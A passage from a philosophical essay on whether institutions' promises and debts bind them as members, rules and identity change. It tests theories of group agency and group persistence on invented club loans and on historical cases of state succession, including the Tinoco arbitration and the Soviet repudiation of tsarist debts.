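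The argument leaves out the possibility of a limited power to borrow. A club can authorise its treasurer to borrow up to £60,000 and repay it from subscriptions without making anyone sovereign. Fleming's version allows this because he thinks political authorisation is partial, temporary and conditional, whereas Hobbes thought it unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. Crignon, in *Crignon on Leviathan on a Leash*, observes that Fleming goes further than Hobbes. Fleming accepts this, since Hobbes's sovereign states could not have bound themselves by treaty.

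Suppose the club's rules capped borrowing at £20,000 and the treasurer signed for £60,000 anyway. Hobbes would hold the treasurer alone liable, because an agreement binds the author when the actor's authority is evident but binds only the actor when that authority is pretended. A lender who doesn't check takes the risk. If the bank asks for proof of authority and gets none, it can withdraw, but if it knowingly accepts the treasurer's word instead, the treasurer becomes its debtor.

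Fleming holds states to a stricter standard. He counts a soldier's intentional killing of a civilian as an act of the state, even if the soldier exceeded his powers. Yet when Lechner objects that this plays down authorisation, Fleming replies that only an authorised representative can act for a state, and that anyone else impersonates it.

These two claims are consistent only if what matters is authority to hold an office, not permission for each act performed in it. The treasurer held the office but had no permission for this loan, while a fraudster with stolen letterhead would have had neither. The club still has a better case for refusing to pay than the state does, because the bank could have asked to see the club's rules, while the civilian could not have asked to see the soldier's orders.

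Fleming also sets a low bar for the authority to govern. A substantial number of subjects must accept the government as legitimate. He thinks Argentina's last military regime probably met this bar. He argues that if only decent governments counted as authorised, repressive states would never be responsible for anything.

### French's decision structure

Hobbes traced a group's promise back to a grant of power. Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), looked instead at how an organisation reaches its decisions. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is a chart of positions and levels that shows who answers to whom. The second is a set of rules, including basic policies, for recognising which decisions are the corporation's own.

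Suppose the rowing club requires a committee vote and the treasurer's signature for any loan, and its constitution lists housing boats among its aims. One committee member voted for the boathouse because her brother is a builder, and another because he wanted a bar. On French's theory, the rules turn these votes into a decision the club made for its own reason, which was to house its boats, much as the rules of chess turn pushing a piece of wood into a move. The club is therefore the borrower, and it remains the borrower after all forty members have left, because its organizational chart lists a treasurer and a committee rather than the people who filled those positions.

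But organisations often don't follow their charts when they make decisions. If the chair and the treasurer agreed the loan informally and the committee never voted, French's rules seem to imply that the club did not borrow, even though it has used the boathouse for nine years. Treating the club's habits as its real rules would avoid this, but then a treasurer who regularly ignored the committee would eventually gain the right to do so.

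French's structure also explains how the club made its decision, but not why that decision, unlike a mere plan, gave the club an obligation to the bank.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert (2022) argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that people who act together have obligations to one another, and that each needs the others' agreement to leave early. She explains both by a *joint commitment*, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to commit themselves together, so that everyone knows the others have done so. None of them can then cancel it alone, and each has standing to rebuke anyone who breaks it. Gilbert calls people with such a commitment a *plural subject*, but she does not mean that a new centre of consciousness arises.

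The forty rowers can jointly commit themselves to accept, as a body, whatever the committee and the treasurer decide, so they don't each have to agree to the loan. Gilbert treats agreements and promises as joint commitments too, so the loan creates another one between the club and the bank. This explains why the members can't cancel the debt without the bank's consent, even by a unanimous vote. At signing, the forty owe the money as a body, not £1,500 each. The treasurer's resignation is not a breach, because a club's rules normally let people leave after giving notice, which amounts to consent in advance.

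A rower who joins in the fourth year never stated any readiness to repay a loan. But according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, actions can also express readiness if the background makes their meaning clear, though sometimes it takes a series of actions over time. The newcomer pays a subscription, votes at meetings and keeps a boat in the new boathouse, which together could express that readiness.

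A joint commitment also doesn't need to list its parties by name. Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* allows for large populations identified by a common feature, such as belonging to the same club. The commitment can also be to a general rule about what members must do in certain circumstances. If the rowers' rule is that members fund whatever the club owes, the newcomer joins in a commitment to that rule, and so helps take on a loan she may never have heard of.

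Once the original forty have gone, their replacements owe the money as a body, provided they joined while others were still keeping up the commitment. A sudden change is harder for the theory to explain. If all forty resigned on the same day and gave the keys to forty strangers, the strangers could commit themselves to running a rowing club but not to repaying the loan. They might still owe the bank something for using the boathouse, but not because of a joint commitment.

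Pettit asks less of latecomers than Gilbert does. In *Five elements of group agency*, he requires both founders and latecomers to go along knowingly with what the group's organisation demands of them. They need not do so willingly or have had an acceptable alternative, so a worker who took the job to avoid starving still counts as a member. This describes large institutions more realistically than Gilbert's open readiness does. But members who go along with an organisation do not obviously take on its obligations by doing so.

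Kopec and Miller (2018) raise a more general objection in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, with counterexamples meant to show that people can share an intention without a joint commitment, and vice versa. Even if they are right, the bank's position hardly changes, because a club can owe £6,000 that nobody in it intends to pay.

### Bratman's shared procedures

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Michael Bratman explains institutions in terms of the ordinary human ability to plan. A person's plan to row on Saturday settles, for the time being, what they will do then and rules out conflicting plans. Several people can share a plan, or a more general policy, when each intends that they carry it out together, each person's intention depends on the others', and all this is common knowledge among them. Some shared policies concern procedures. For example, members of a rowing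 club may share a policy of treating as settled whatever the committee approves and the treasurer signs.

When the committee approves the loan, this procedure gives the club an intention to repay it. The members don't need a shared intention about the loan itself. They don't all have to share the policy either, since some may go along just to avoid trouble. Bratman also thinks that an institution can have intentions without the many connected attitudes found in a human mind. Gradual turnover therefore does little harm. Newcomers learn how the club does things, and the procedure continues as long as enough of the current members keep to the policy.

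Bratman has long argued against Gilbert that people can share an intention without having obligations to one another. For example, two singers can perform a duet after agreeing that either may stop at any time. In his view, the obligations that usually accompany shared activity come from general moral principles, such as the principle that people should not let down those they have encouraged to rely on them.

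On that approach, the bank has a claim because the club invited it to count on repayment, and the claim can outlast the policy. If the members in the ninth year stopped holding meetings and forgot about the committee, the club might no longer intend to repay, but it would still owe the same amount. Bratman explains how the club could make the promise, but explaining why the club must still keep it requires a further moral principle that applies to clubs.

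### Whether a group's promise binds like a person's

In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2016), Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith argue that group agents, like individuals, can have obligations to keep promises, avoid causing harm, return benefits received from injustice, favour the people close to them and help the needy. They add that these obligations count as much in determining what a group should do overall as they do for an individual.

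The argument is persuasive for promises. Someone who promises to repay a loan gives the lender a reason to lend, and can later weigh that promise against other demands and act on the result. A club with a working committee can do all of this. Parity also means that a club has the same excuses as a person. If in the ninth year it could afford either the instalment or repairs to an unsafe boat that its juniors use, but not both, it should repair the boat and ask the bank for more time, as a decent person would.

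The parity is harder to extend to guilt. Fleming argues that a state can't be culpable, because culpability requires a wrongful intention and intentions don't pass from a representative to the one represented. He points out that states owe reparation for wrongful acts under international law, but that the UN International Law Commission's articles on the subject leave out guilt and punishment. A debtor incapable of guilt can still owe money, so the argument about promises can succeed even if Fleming is right about blame.

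### Whether the club is a party to the loan at all

In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), Kirk Ludwig argues that statements about what institutions do are really about individual people, the roles they hold and the rules that give those roles their powers. He thinks the club is not a forty-first party in addition to its members, though the theories above can make it sound like one. The treasurer's signature counts as the club's because people accept a rule that lets someone in that role commit the club's funds. On his account, "the club promised" means that someone in a certain role did something that, under accepted rules, requires whoever holds certain roles later to pay the bank out of certain money.

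Unlike Quinton's tally of opinions, Ludwig's longer statement includes roles, rules and past events, so it can be true in the ninth year even though no present member promised anything. His theory resembles Hobbes's, at least as Pettit sees it. Townsend says that List and Pettit call the Hobbesian view a "redundant realism", because one can express everything it implies about a group in terms of individuals. They mean this as a criticism, but Ludwig could see it as a reason to accept the view.

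In the ordinary case, his reduction changes nothing about what anyone owes. The bank receives £6,000 a year plus interest from the same account, and the current treasurer arranges the payment, which the former treasurer no longer has to do. But the reduction changes what needs justifying. If the club is a debtor in its own right, a rower who joined last month is only helping it to pay. If "the club owes" means that certain people must pay, she has acquired a duty that began when a stranger signed for the loan, and she can reasonably ask why. Those who believe in group debtors must also answer her, since the club gets its money from its members.

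The two views agree even if the club empties. Suppose that in the tenth year all the members drift away without dissolving the club, and the last instalment is unpaid. On Ludwig's view, nobody holds a role to which the duty to pay could attach. A club without members also can't form a judgement or act on one, so it is no longer a group agent, and nobody is left to play Fleming's character. On any of these views, the bank's only practical remedy is a claim on the boathouse.

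## What makes it the same institution, and whether sameness is needed

While the rowing club was repaying its loan, nobody had reason to doubt which club had borrowed the money. It kept its name, bank account and boathouse, and only the people changed. Other institutions change far more, as when they rewrite their rules, move into a new line of business, merge, split, or close and start again years later. If a promise binds only the party that made it, anyone holding an old promise needs to know whether that party still exists. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they disagree about what a group is.

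### What a group is and what it can survive

Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, tests several theories on an imaginary climbing club. Three friends, Bear, Ponyo and Gattsu, start the club in 2010. Bear picks the climbs, Ponyo decides how long to stay, and Gattsu chooses where to have lunch. Gattsu dies in 2011. In 2015 the sport surges in popularity, and so many people join that organising lunch becomes impossible and Gattsu's old job disappears. Bear becomes president, Ponyo keeps the records, and the club acquires a treasurer. In 2019 interest fades and the remaining members close the club.

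Most people would say that one club existed from 2010 to 2019. Suppose that in 2010 it also promised the farmer who owns the track to the rocks $600 a year until 2040 towards upkeep. To collect in 2016, the farmer needs a theory on which the 2016 club is the same club that made the promise.

On the simplest theory, a group is its members taken together, which philosophers call a *plurality*. The club of 2010 is then Bear, Ponyo and Gattsu, and it ends when Gattsu dies. Horden and López de Sa, who defend the theory, reply that "the club" can refer to different people at different times, much as "the temperature" refers to different readings. When we say the temperature is rising, we don't mean that the number ninety is rising. Hanschmann answers that surviving means continuing to exist, which a series of different pluralities doesn't do. Their reply doesn't help the farmer either, since a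 promise from one collection of people gives the farmer no claim on the next.

Identifying the club with the set of its current members has the same result. In the philosopher Nikk Effingham's more elaborate version, the club is a set that pairs every moment, in every possible history, with the people who are members then. This set lists Gattsu under 2010 but not under 2012, so the club can change its membership. But sets never come to an end, and the club closed in 2019. Effingham suggests that the set has no location once it lists no members. Hanschmann points out that a set of numbers also has no location but still exists.

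Hanschmann prefers to compare a club with a material object. A table remains the same table when a carpenter replaces one of its legs, and people can similarly make up a club without being identical to it. On this view, the club survives Gattsu's death and the end of the lunch job, and it ceases to exist in 2019. The view also implies that a club without members doesn't exist. Hanschmann accepts this because a group without members could not affect anything in the material world.

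Katherine Ritchie's theory gives more weight to organisation. She defines a structure as a network of relations that provides places, such as treasurer or ordinary member, and a group as a structure whose places particular people have filled. New people can take over these places, so the theory accounts well for turnover. It also explains the exceptions, because a place can require a particular person. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) gives the example of the band Florence and the Machine, whose musicians have changed since 2007 but which would probably not survive the replacement of its singer, Florence Welch.

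Hanschmann objects that Ritchie's conditions are too strict about the structure itself. On Ritchie's account, people realise a structure only while every place in it is filled. When the lunch job lapses in 2015, one place in the original structure falls vacant, so the original club no longer exists. Nokia would not have lasted either. It began in 1865 as a paper manufacturer, but by the 1990s it was concentrating on telecommunications and no longer needed anyone to press and dry wood pulp.

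### How far the rules can change

Ritchie later wrote that her view lets groups persist through changes in structure as well as in membership, but she did not explain how much change is too much. Lasagni proposes that a group survives a change of structure as long as the structure's *grounds* allow it. These grounds are the social facts on which every structure rests, such as a charter, a contract or a settled habit.

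Lasagni's main example is a committee that picks the winner of a competition and switches from majority to unanimous voting. If its charter allows both methods, or lets the members choose, the same committee continues. If the charter forbids unanimous voting, a committee that votes unanimously is a different one. If the charter doesn't mention a change, such as the members' decision to elect a spokesperson, the committee survives unless the change conflicts with some other ground, such as an outside authority's right to make all appointments. By the same test, the Italian parliament survived the cut from 945 to 600 members that voters approved in 2020, because the cut and the way it came about were compatible with the constitution.

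The climbing club passes this test if the founders' understanding left members free to reorganise. But the example of the forbidden vote is hard to accept. Lasagni expects such a vote to bring sanctions, yet sanctions make sense only if the committee that broke the rules still exists. If the vote ended the committee, anyone it had made a promise to would also lose that promise through the committee's own misconduct. It seems better to say that the vote is invalid and the committee continues.

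The grounds can also change. A company can amend its statutes by an agreed procedure, but the habits and beliefs that hold a family together may shift without anyone deciding to change them. Lasagni leaves open how much change of this kind a group can survive.

### Groups that choose their past

Poland lost its independence in 1795, regained it in 1918, lost it again in 1939 and re-emerged in 1945. Its territory, population and constitution were different each time. Jansen (2007) argues in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities* that the Poles nevertheless re-established the same state each time because they wanted to, though they could have founded a new one. On this view, a group can cease to exist and later exist again, as a clock does when a repairer takes it apart and reassembles it.

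Jansen thinks that a group can often regard an earlier body either as an earlier phase of itself or as a mere precursor, and that the historical facts may fit both views. For example, the United States Senate counts as one continuing body, while each Congress has its own number.

Jansen limits this freedom in two ways. Only one re-established state at a time can be identical to the old one, and other people have to accept the claim. An enthusiast who revived an ancient kingdom and claimed its land would persuade nobody. In Jansen's simplified account of Germany after the Second World War, both new states set themselves up as successors to the Reich, but only West Germany accepted its liabilities. East Germany described itself as a new anti-fascist state of workers and peasants, and treated the Nazis as a matter for the West. Neither state could have maintained its account of itself without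 the consent of the victorious Allies.

The theory explains how national histories take the shape they do, but a group that can choose its past has an obvious reason to choose one without debts. Jansen gives part of the answer, arguing that a couple would still be married if a cosmic accident wiped out every memory and record of the wedding. Similarly, the port authority would still owe the village if a fire destroyed its minutes. If forgetting a promise doesn't cancel it, it is hard to see how redescribing the group that made it could.

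The theories differ as follows in what they let the climbing club survive.

| What the club is | Replacing a member | Reorganising the jobs | Closing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its members taken together, or the set of them | no | yes | yes, while the members live |
| Effingham's set of members at every moment | yes | yes | yes, because sets never end |
| A whole made up of its members (Hanschmann) | yes | yes | no |
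| A filled structure (Ritchie, as Hanschmann reads her) | yes, unless a place requires that person | no, if a place falls vacant | no |
| A filled structure with flexible rules (Lasagni) | yes, with the same exception | yes, within what its grounds allow | no |
| A group that partly decides its past (Jansen) | yes, in many cases | often for the group to decide | no, but members can re-establish it |

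### What people count as the same institution

These theories all appeal at some point to what most people would say, and psychologists have tested some of those judgements. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues asked participants whether a school in Nazi Germany was still the same school after new administrators took over. The story had four versions. The school at first either teaches ordinary academic subjects or neglects them to teach Nazi ideology, and under the new administrators it either continues as before or switches to the other curriculum.

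Diamantis (2022) reports in *Corporate Identity* that people were significantly more likely to call a school a different school when its curriculum had switched. The administrators changed in every version, so their replacement can't explain the difference. The direction of a moral change also matters. People are generally more likely to see a thing as the same when it improves than when it gets worse, but something they regard as bad at heart, such as a Nazi school, seems to lose its identity when it improves.

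Rose, Schaffer and Tobia (2020) argued that purpose explains people's judgments about whether a thing has persisted. They ran four studies that set moral value against purpose, and used causal modelling to separate the two influences. Only purpose directly affected these judgments. The school story alone can't show which explanation is right, because teaching Nazi ideology was both what was wrong with the school and its purpose. A school that gives it up for arithmetic has become better and has also changed its purpose.

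On either explanation, people don't think an institution ends when new people take it over. But using either one to decide who owes what would give strange results. Someone who lent Nokia money when it made paper would not expect the debt to vanish because the company had taken up telephones. "Same" is also ambiguous. Someone who says a school is no longer the same may mean only that it has changed a great deal, as people say of a friend after a divorce. It would have been better to test views about debts by asking whether the reformed school still had to pay its coal merchant.

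### The law's view

American criminal law has what Diamantis calls a "rather stubborn view" of corporate identity. A company remains liable for an old crime after it has replaced its owners and managers and overhauled its internal controls. If it merges with another company, the combined company is liable for what either did before, and if it splits, prosecutors may be able to pursue both parts. Liability ends only when the company ceases to exist, for instance because a state revokes its charter or a court strips it of all its assets.

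The law has no explicit doctrine of corporate identity, so Diamantis reconstructs one from these rules. His reconstruction depends on the principle that the law should punish only whoever committed the crime. Without that principle, the same rules could equally mean that liability passes from one company to a different one. The principle has never applied to debts, which someone other than the debtor can pay, as an executor does when settling a dead person's debts.

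An earlier article, *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis, 2018), proposed bringing the law closer to ordinary judgement. Under this proposal, a company counts as the one that committed a crime only while it keeps the fault that caused the crime, such as a sales culture that rewards fraud. A company that corrects the fault becomes a new company for the purposes of criminal law and escapes punishment. Diamantis argues that this would give companies a strong reason to look for their own faults and repair them. A cynical company could commit a crime, take the profit and reform at once, but it would have to correct the fault completely to escape punishment, so it could not repeat the scheme.

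Diamantis limits the theory to punishment and says that compensating victims requires a different approach. The limit is necessary. Suppose the climbing club promised the farmer $600 a year because its founders never checked what they could afford. If appointing a careful treasurer corrected this fault and so produced a new club, the appointment would also cancel the debt to the farmer.

### Splits and mergers

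Now suppose that in 2019 the club splits instead of closing. Half the members form a bouldering club and the other half a rope-climbing club, and each club takes half the money, equipment and officers. The two new clubs have equally good claims to be the old one.

They can't both be right. Numerical identity is symmetric and transitive, so if the old club were identical to both the bouldering club and the rope-climbing club, those two would be identical to each other. But they have separate accounts and meet on different days, so they are plainly two clubs. A merger creates the same problem in reverse, since two separate clubs can't both be identical to the one that results.

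If neither new club is the old one, and promises bind only their makers, the farmer's claim disappears even though all of the old club's members and money are still around. If just one of them is the old club, nothing in the facts determines which. If the members could decide, as Jansen's theory might suggest, they would have a motive to choose whichever club had less money.

*Four-dimensionalism*, the view that things extend through time as well as space, offers a more ingenious solution. Two clubs could have shared a single past until 2019, just as two routes can share a road before they diverge. Diamantis adopts this view because it makes splits and mergers logically consistent, but admits that it takes "some mental gymnastics". After a merger, for instance, three companies might occupy the same place. The view would also mean that the farmer, who dealt with one small club in 2010, had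 really been dealing with two.

In *States' culpability through time* (2024), Stephanie Collins objects that four-dimensionalism only postpones the difficulty, because we would still have to decide which later stages of an institution belong with which earlier ones when we assign blame. She also doubts that intuitions about human beings are a reliable guide here. People don't split or merge as states and companies regularly do, so our ideas about identity and guilt developed without having to cover such cases.

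### Descent in place of identity

Collins asks whether present states can be culpable for wrongs that happened before they existed. She thinks this matters because only a culpable party can owe an apology or redress for the wrong itself. A state that merely benefits from an old injustice may have other obligations.

She first rejects some familiar tests of whether a state is still the same one. International law is too vague, and in any case moral philosophers don't let the law settle when a human being is to blame. She rejects territory because it would let a guilty state shed its guilt by conquering new land, and would make an Indigenous people that recovered its country inherit the guilt of its colonisers.

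Her alternative is *descent*. A state has structures, procedures and values that make it an agent, and its decisions, attitudes and character express them. Any given wrong stems from some of these features. A later state inherits culpability to the extent that its own features developed from those. The inherited features must be central to the later state, and it must endorse them. A state that could change an institution but doesn't counts as tacitly endorsing it. Features that a state has only because of threats it could not reasonably resist don't count.

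The growth must also come from within, meaning that the procedures and customs in place at the time allowed each step. This resembles Hobbes's unbroken succession of representatives, except that it covers values as well as offices. Influence and similarity aren't enough. If a gang of young racists imitates an older group that it admires, it doesn't become guilty of the older group's crimes.

Descent comes in degrees. It is stronger when more of the later state's features came from the features that led to the wrong, when these inherited features are more central, and when the state would keep them in a wider range of circumstances. Descent can also branch. If a state divides in two, both parts can inherit its guilt without being identical to it or to each other, so neither can escape that guilt by seceding.

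### Australia and Britain

Collins begins with a case she regards as beyond doubt. During the twentieth century, Australian officials took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to missions, state-run homes and white adoptive families. The prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised on Australia's behalf in 2008, though much of this happened before he was born. Australia's institutions had changed in the intervening decades, but each version developed out of the one before. Collins asks why the same reasoning should stop at the date Australia became a separate state.

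Collins tentatively concludes that Australia is culpable for Britain's invasion of the continent, though she leaves the details to historians. One reason is that British procedures allowed each stage of Australia's separation from Britain. British colonists arrived in 1788, and six colonies remained under the British Parliament for more than a century, until it passed the Australian constitution in 1900. Appeals could still go from Australia's High Court to the Privy Council in London until 1975, and Britain kept some power to legislate for Australia until 1986. Collins also says that Australian ideas of ownership and belonging have strong roots in the British attitudes that supported colonisation.

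The conclusion doesn't make Australia guilty of everything Britain did. Collins admits that Australia's culpability for Britain's conduct in Canada may depend on how broadly one describes the features behind that conduct. If they are Britain's specific decisions about settling Canada, Australia isn't culpable, because those decisions had little to do with how it developed. But she suggests that Australia might be culpable if the relevant feature is British imperialism in general, since Australia grew out of that too. This uncertainty makes it hard to draft an apology, and would make it even harder to calculate compensation.

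A harder consequence is that a puppet government installed by an invader inherits blame for the invasion of its own country if it takes over and endorses the invader's methods. Collins accepts this, and adds that most of the population would not share the blame. That is plausible if the government consists of willing collaborators.

### Whether reform is an escape

The endorsement requirement might seem to let a guilty institution escape blame by renouncing the values behind its crime. Collins raises this objection against other theories. The philosopher Paul Sheehy suggested that a group may be responsible for past deeds if it has continued to endorse the attitudes that produced them, and Diamantis ties identity to the persistence of a criminal trait. On both views, she argues, a reformed organisation is no longer to blame. That would clear present-day Germany of the Holocaust, contrary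 to what most Germans accept. It would also make it hard to understand why Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, fell to his knees at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising.

Her own requirement is instead that the later state endorse the features it has now, which may be quite unlike the ones they grew out of. A democratic Germany that endorses its own courts and constitution can therefore remain culpable for the crimes of the dictatorship, if an unbroken line of development connects the two. Renouncing the past isn't enough to end the blame, but reform may reduce it, since a state that has replaced most of its institutions presumably has fewer features that came from the old ones.

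The German case creates a different difficulty for Collins, because the Nazi state did not reform itself by its own procedures. Foreign armies defeated it, and the Allies governed the country until 1949. By her own test, a change from outside belongs to a different line of development, so descent seems to fail in the example she uses against her rivals. She answers that the line doesn't have to run through a state the whole time, and that between 1945 and 1949 it ran through the German nation.

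That answer brings her close to the political philosopher David Miller, whose *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) she criticises. In a passage that Collins quotes, Miller suggests that few European countries still have the state that governed them in 1750, because borders and regimes have changed so often. He therefore assigns responsibility for historical injustice to nations, which he understands as cultural groups. A nation can outlast the state that governs it, as in Jansen's history of Poland, where patriots kept the hope of independence alive through a century without a Polish state.

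Collins replies that Miller gives up on states too soon, because he assumes that a state can be guilty only if it is identical to the one that did the wrong. If a state can inherit guilt from a predecessor, the upheavals since 1750 matter less. Nations are also poorly suited to commitments. A nation without a government has no procedure for making a promise, nobody with authority to sign for it and no treasury to pay from, so it could not have taken out the Lekdijk loan. It might still carry a share of blame, or a memory of what happened, from one state to the next.

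### From blame to promises

Collins developed descent to explain blame, and she notes in passing that obligations can pass between generations without culpability. She doesn't apply her view to promises, but extending it to them is a useful test of whether descent could replace identity altogether.

Tracing obligations by descent gives the right result in some cases. The enlarged climbing club of 2015 grew out of the founders' club by steps that the founders' arrangements allowed, so it owes the farmer the $600. It would still owe the money if its members became much less generous than the founders, because descent doesn't require the later institution to resemble the earlier one. If the club splits, the farmer can seek payment from both new clubs without having to prove that either is identical to the old one.

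Blame comes in degrees, so it makes sense for an institution's distant descendant to deserve less of it. Applying the same reasoning to debts causes trouble, because the $600 owed to the farmer doesn't shrink as the club changes. If it did, lenders could hardly rely on long-term loans, since a borrower's debt would shrink as its institutions evolved.

Blame can also multiply in a way that debt can't. Britain and Australia may both be culpable for the invasion of Australia, and an apology from one doesn't make an apology from the other redundant. Australia's public finances also grew out of British institutions, but nobody thinks that someone who lent money to the British Treasury in 1890 could have billed Australia for part of the loan, since Britain still existed and owed all of it.

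A more serious problem is that descent follows attitudes, which are the wrong guide to who owes a debt. Suppose the founders promised to pay the farmer because they believed in good relations with landowners. When the club splits, the bouldering club keeps this policy but gets no money, while the rope-climbing club gets the entire bank balance and has never cared about landowners. Asking which club inherited the attitudes behind an act makes sense for blame, but the farmer reasonably wants to know where the money went. If the debt followed the attitudes, any group could escape a promise by splitting in two and giving all its savings to the half that didn't keep its principles.

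Blame is a judgement about an agent, so the agent's character and history are relevant to how much it deserves. A promise differs because it gives someone else a claim that doesn't depend on whether the promisor has since become better or worse. The climbing club can't pass its promise to a different debtor unless the farmer agrees, just as the rowers couldn't cancel their loan without the bank's consent. Similarly, in law, a company that spins off part of its business generally can't transfer its liabilities to the new company without the consent of those it owes, as Diamantis notes.

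A debt can pass even where descent is doubtful. The state, not the boards themselves, issued the royal decree that abolished the old Dutch water boards in 1994. One could argue that the change was still internal, because a water board's own constitution always left room for such a decree. Yale has a right to its interest either way, because the debt passed to a successor. Jansen says a successor is by definition a different body from its predecessor, as an heir is a different person from the deceased, but it still takes over the predecessor's rights and liabilities.

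An institution owes what it promised for as long as it remains the same institution. A different institution can also owe it, if it has taken over the obligation or the resources that were meant to meet it. Creditors therefore have less need to know whether a group is still the same one, but when a debtor divides, they still need to know how much they can demand from each successor. The farmer should receive $600 a year from the two new clubs together, but neither identity nor descent determines whether each club owes $300 or the farmer can demand the full $600 from either.

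## Debts and treaties after governments fall and states break up

International lawyers have long faced the farmer's question on a larger scale, because states change their rulers, and sometimes their borders, while they still owe money. They distinguish two kinds of event. In a *change of government*, new people take power, perhaps under a new constitution, and the state still owes whatever it owed before. In a *state succession*, one state replaces another in a territory, as Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia in 1993, which raises the question of which treaties and debts the new state takes over.

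The rule for changes of government covers treaties as well as loans. Fleming (2014), in *The Locus of Responsibility in International Relations*, takes an example from the historian E. H. Carr. The Treaty of London of 1839 obliged Britain to defend Belgium. When Germany invaded in 1914, Lord Palmerston, who had signed the treaty, was long dead, and most living Britons had been born after 1839. Carr concluded that "Great Britain" still owed the duty to "Belgium", but he called the personality of states a necessary fiction that keeps their relations stable. This stability gives governments in general a reason to uphold the rule, but a weaker one to a government that would gain by breaking it.

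The law of state succession is less settled. A 1978 convention lets former colonies start without their old ruler's treaties but holds most other new states to their predecessor's. A 1983 convention would divide a broken-up state's debt equitably among its parts, taking into account the property each part receives. Under that rule, the half of the climbing club with the bank balance would pay most of the farmer's $600. But the 1983 convention has never entered into force, as *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*, an article by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, notes.

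### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, whom he accused of seeking unconstitutional re-election. Tinoco then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and replaced the constitution of 1871 with a new one. For two years the courts sat, Congress legislated and no rival government operated in the country. His support then collapsed, and he left for Europe in August 1919. His government fell in September, and the 1871 constitution came back into force.

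In August 1920, Costa Rica's restored Congress passed a Law of Nullities over the president's veto. It cancelled every contract the executive had made with private persons under Tinoco, along with an issue of 15 million colones in banknotes. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones of these notes, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held a concession to look for oil across half the country. Britain took up both claims. According to Denza and Poulsen's *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (2023), it got Costa Rica to accept arbitration partly by sending a gunboat.

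The arbitrator was William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States and a former president. The United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) reprints his award. Taft started from the jurist John Bassett Moore's principle that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Moore's examples included the French kings who, after Napoleon's fall, compensated foreigners for losses his government had caused.

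Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never headed a real government, because he took power in violation of the 1871 constitution. Taft replied that revolutionaries can't be expected to obey the constitution they overthrow. He asked instead whether Tinoco had actually governed, with the people's acquiescence and without a competitor, and found that he had. Even the committee that later called for Tinoco's indictment had admitted that, "sad to relate, the country applauded" his election.

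Costa Rica also objected that Britain had refused to recognise Tinoco's government and so could not now rely on its acts. But twenty other governments had recognised it. Britain had probably followed the United States, which objected to the way Tinoco came to power, and Taft thought a refusal on that ground was weak evidence about whether Tinoco actually held power. Britain's refusal also had not misled the restored government into acting to its own disadvantage.

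Taft therefore held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica and that a later statute could not undo this. He compared the statute to a repeal of a treaty by the American Congress, which is effective in American law but would not stop an international tribunal from giving effect to the rights under the treaty. Taft then asked whether either claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government, and decided that neither would.

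The bank's notes came from a deposit of a million colones that the treasury made in July 1919, when the government was clearly about to fall. Taft traced the money to two payments of $100,000. One went to Tinoco for the expenses of his "approaching trip abroad". The other went to his brother José Joaquín, as four years' advance salary and expenses for a post as minister to Italy that he could not expect to keep. The bank knew that Tinoco would live on the money in exile, and the payment to his brother was an obvious pretence. To succeed, the bank had to show that it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use, and it could not.

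After the brother died in the street violence of August 1919, Costa Rica sued his estate and obtained a mortgage for $100,000 from his widow. Taft, however, awarded this mortgage to the bank. He ruled that Costa Rica could not deny owing the bank for the payment to the brother and also keep what it had recovered of that payment.

The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution. The concession limited the company's taxes for fifty years, and only the two chambers of Congress sitting together could approve such a limit, but the Chamber of Deputies had approved it alone. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company on the same ground.

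Taft thus separated the question of whether a state is still the same state from the question of whether it owes a debt, which Aristotle's democrats had treated as one. Costa Rica had been one state throughout, but it did not owe this money because the loan had served two men rather than the state. The restored government took over the fallen one's legal defences along with its debts. Taft approved of a similar decision that Venezuela did not owe money to an American named Jarvis. Jarvis had supplied a ship and arms for José Antonio Páez's failed insurrection in 1849, and Páez issued government bonds to repay him in 1863, after coming to power. Taft wrote that if anyone owed Jarvis money, it was Páez.

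### The tsar's debts

In February 1918 the new Soviet government annulled the tsar's state loans, including "all foreign loans, without exception". Britain and France replied in March that no authority in Russia could repudiate the imperial government's obligations. Britain had lent the Russian government £500–600 million for the war, according to Denza and Poulsen, and France had put about 4.5 per cent of its national wealth into loans to the empire. French savers eventually registered 1.6 million claims.

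The Soviet government gave several reasons for not paying. In 1921 its foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, wrote that "no people is bound to pay for the chains it had borne", though he offered to recognise pre-war debts in return for concessions. At the Genoa conference in April 1922 the Soviet delegation said that Russia's economic condition justified releasing the country from its liabilities, which assumes that the debt had survived the revolution. Thirteen days later, in May, the delegation rejected that assumption, saying that governments born of revolution need not respect the obligations of those they replace.

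Moscow also claimed the gold that the tsar's government had deposited abroad. Denza and Poulsen suggest that it saw itself as the old government's successor wherever this benefited the Russian people, but found that its negotiators never explained this argument in detail. Jansen's theory that a group partly chooses its past leaves room for this kind of selective inheritance. In the late 1960s, Britain's Foreign Office thought Moscow was unlikely to sue for the tsarist assets in Britain, because suing would imply that it accepted the liabilities too.

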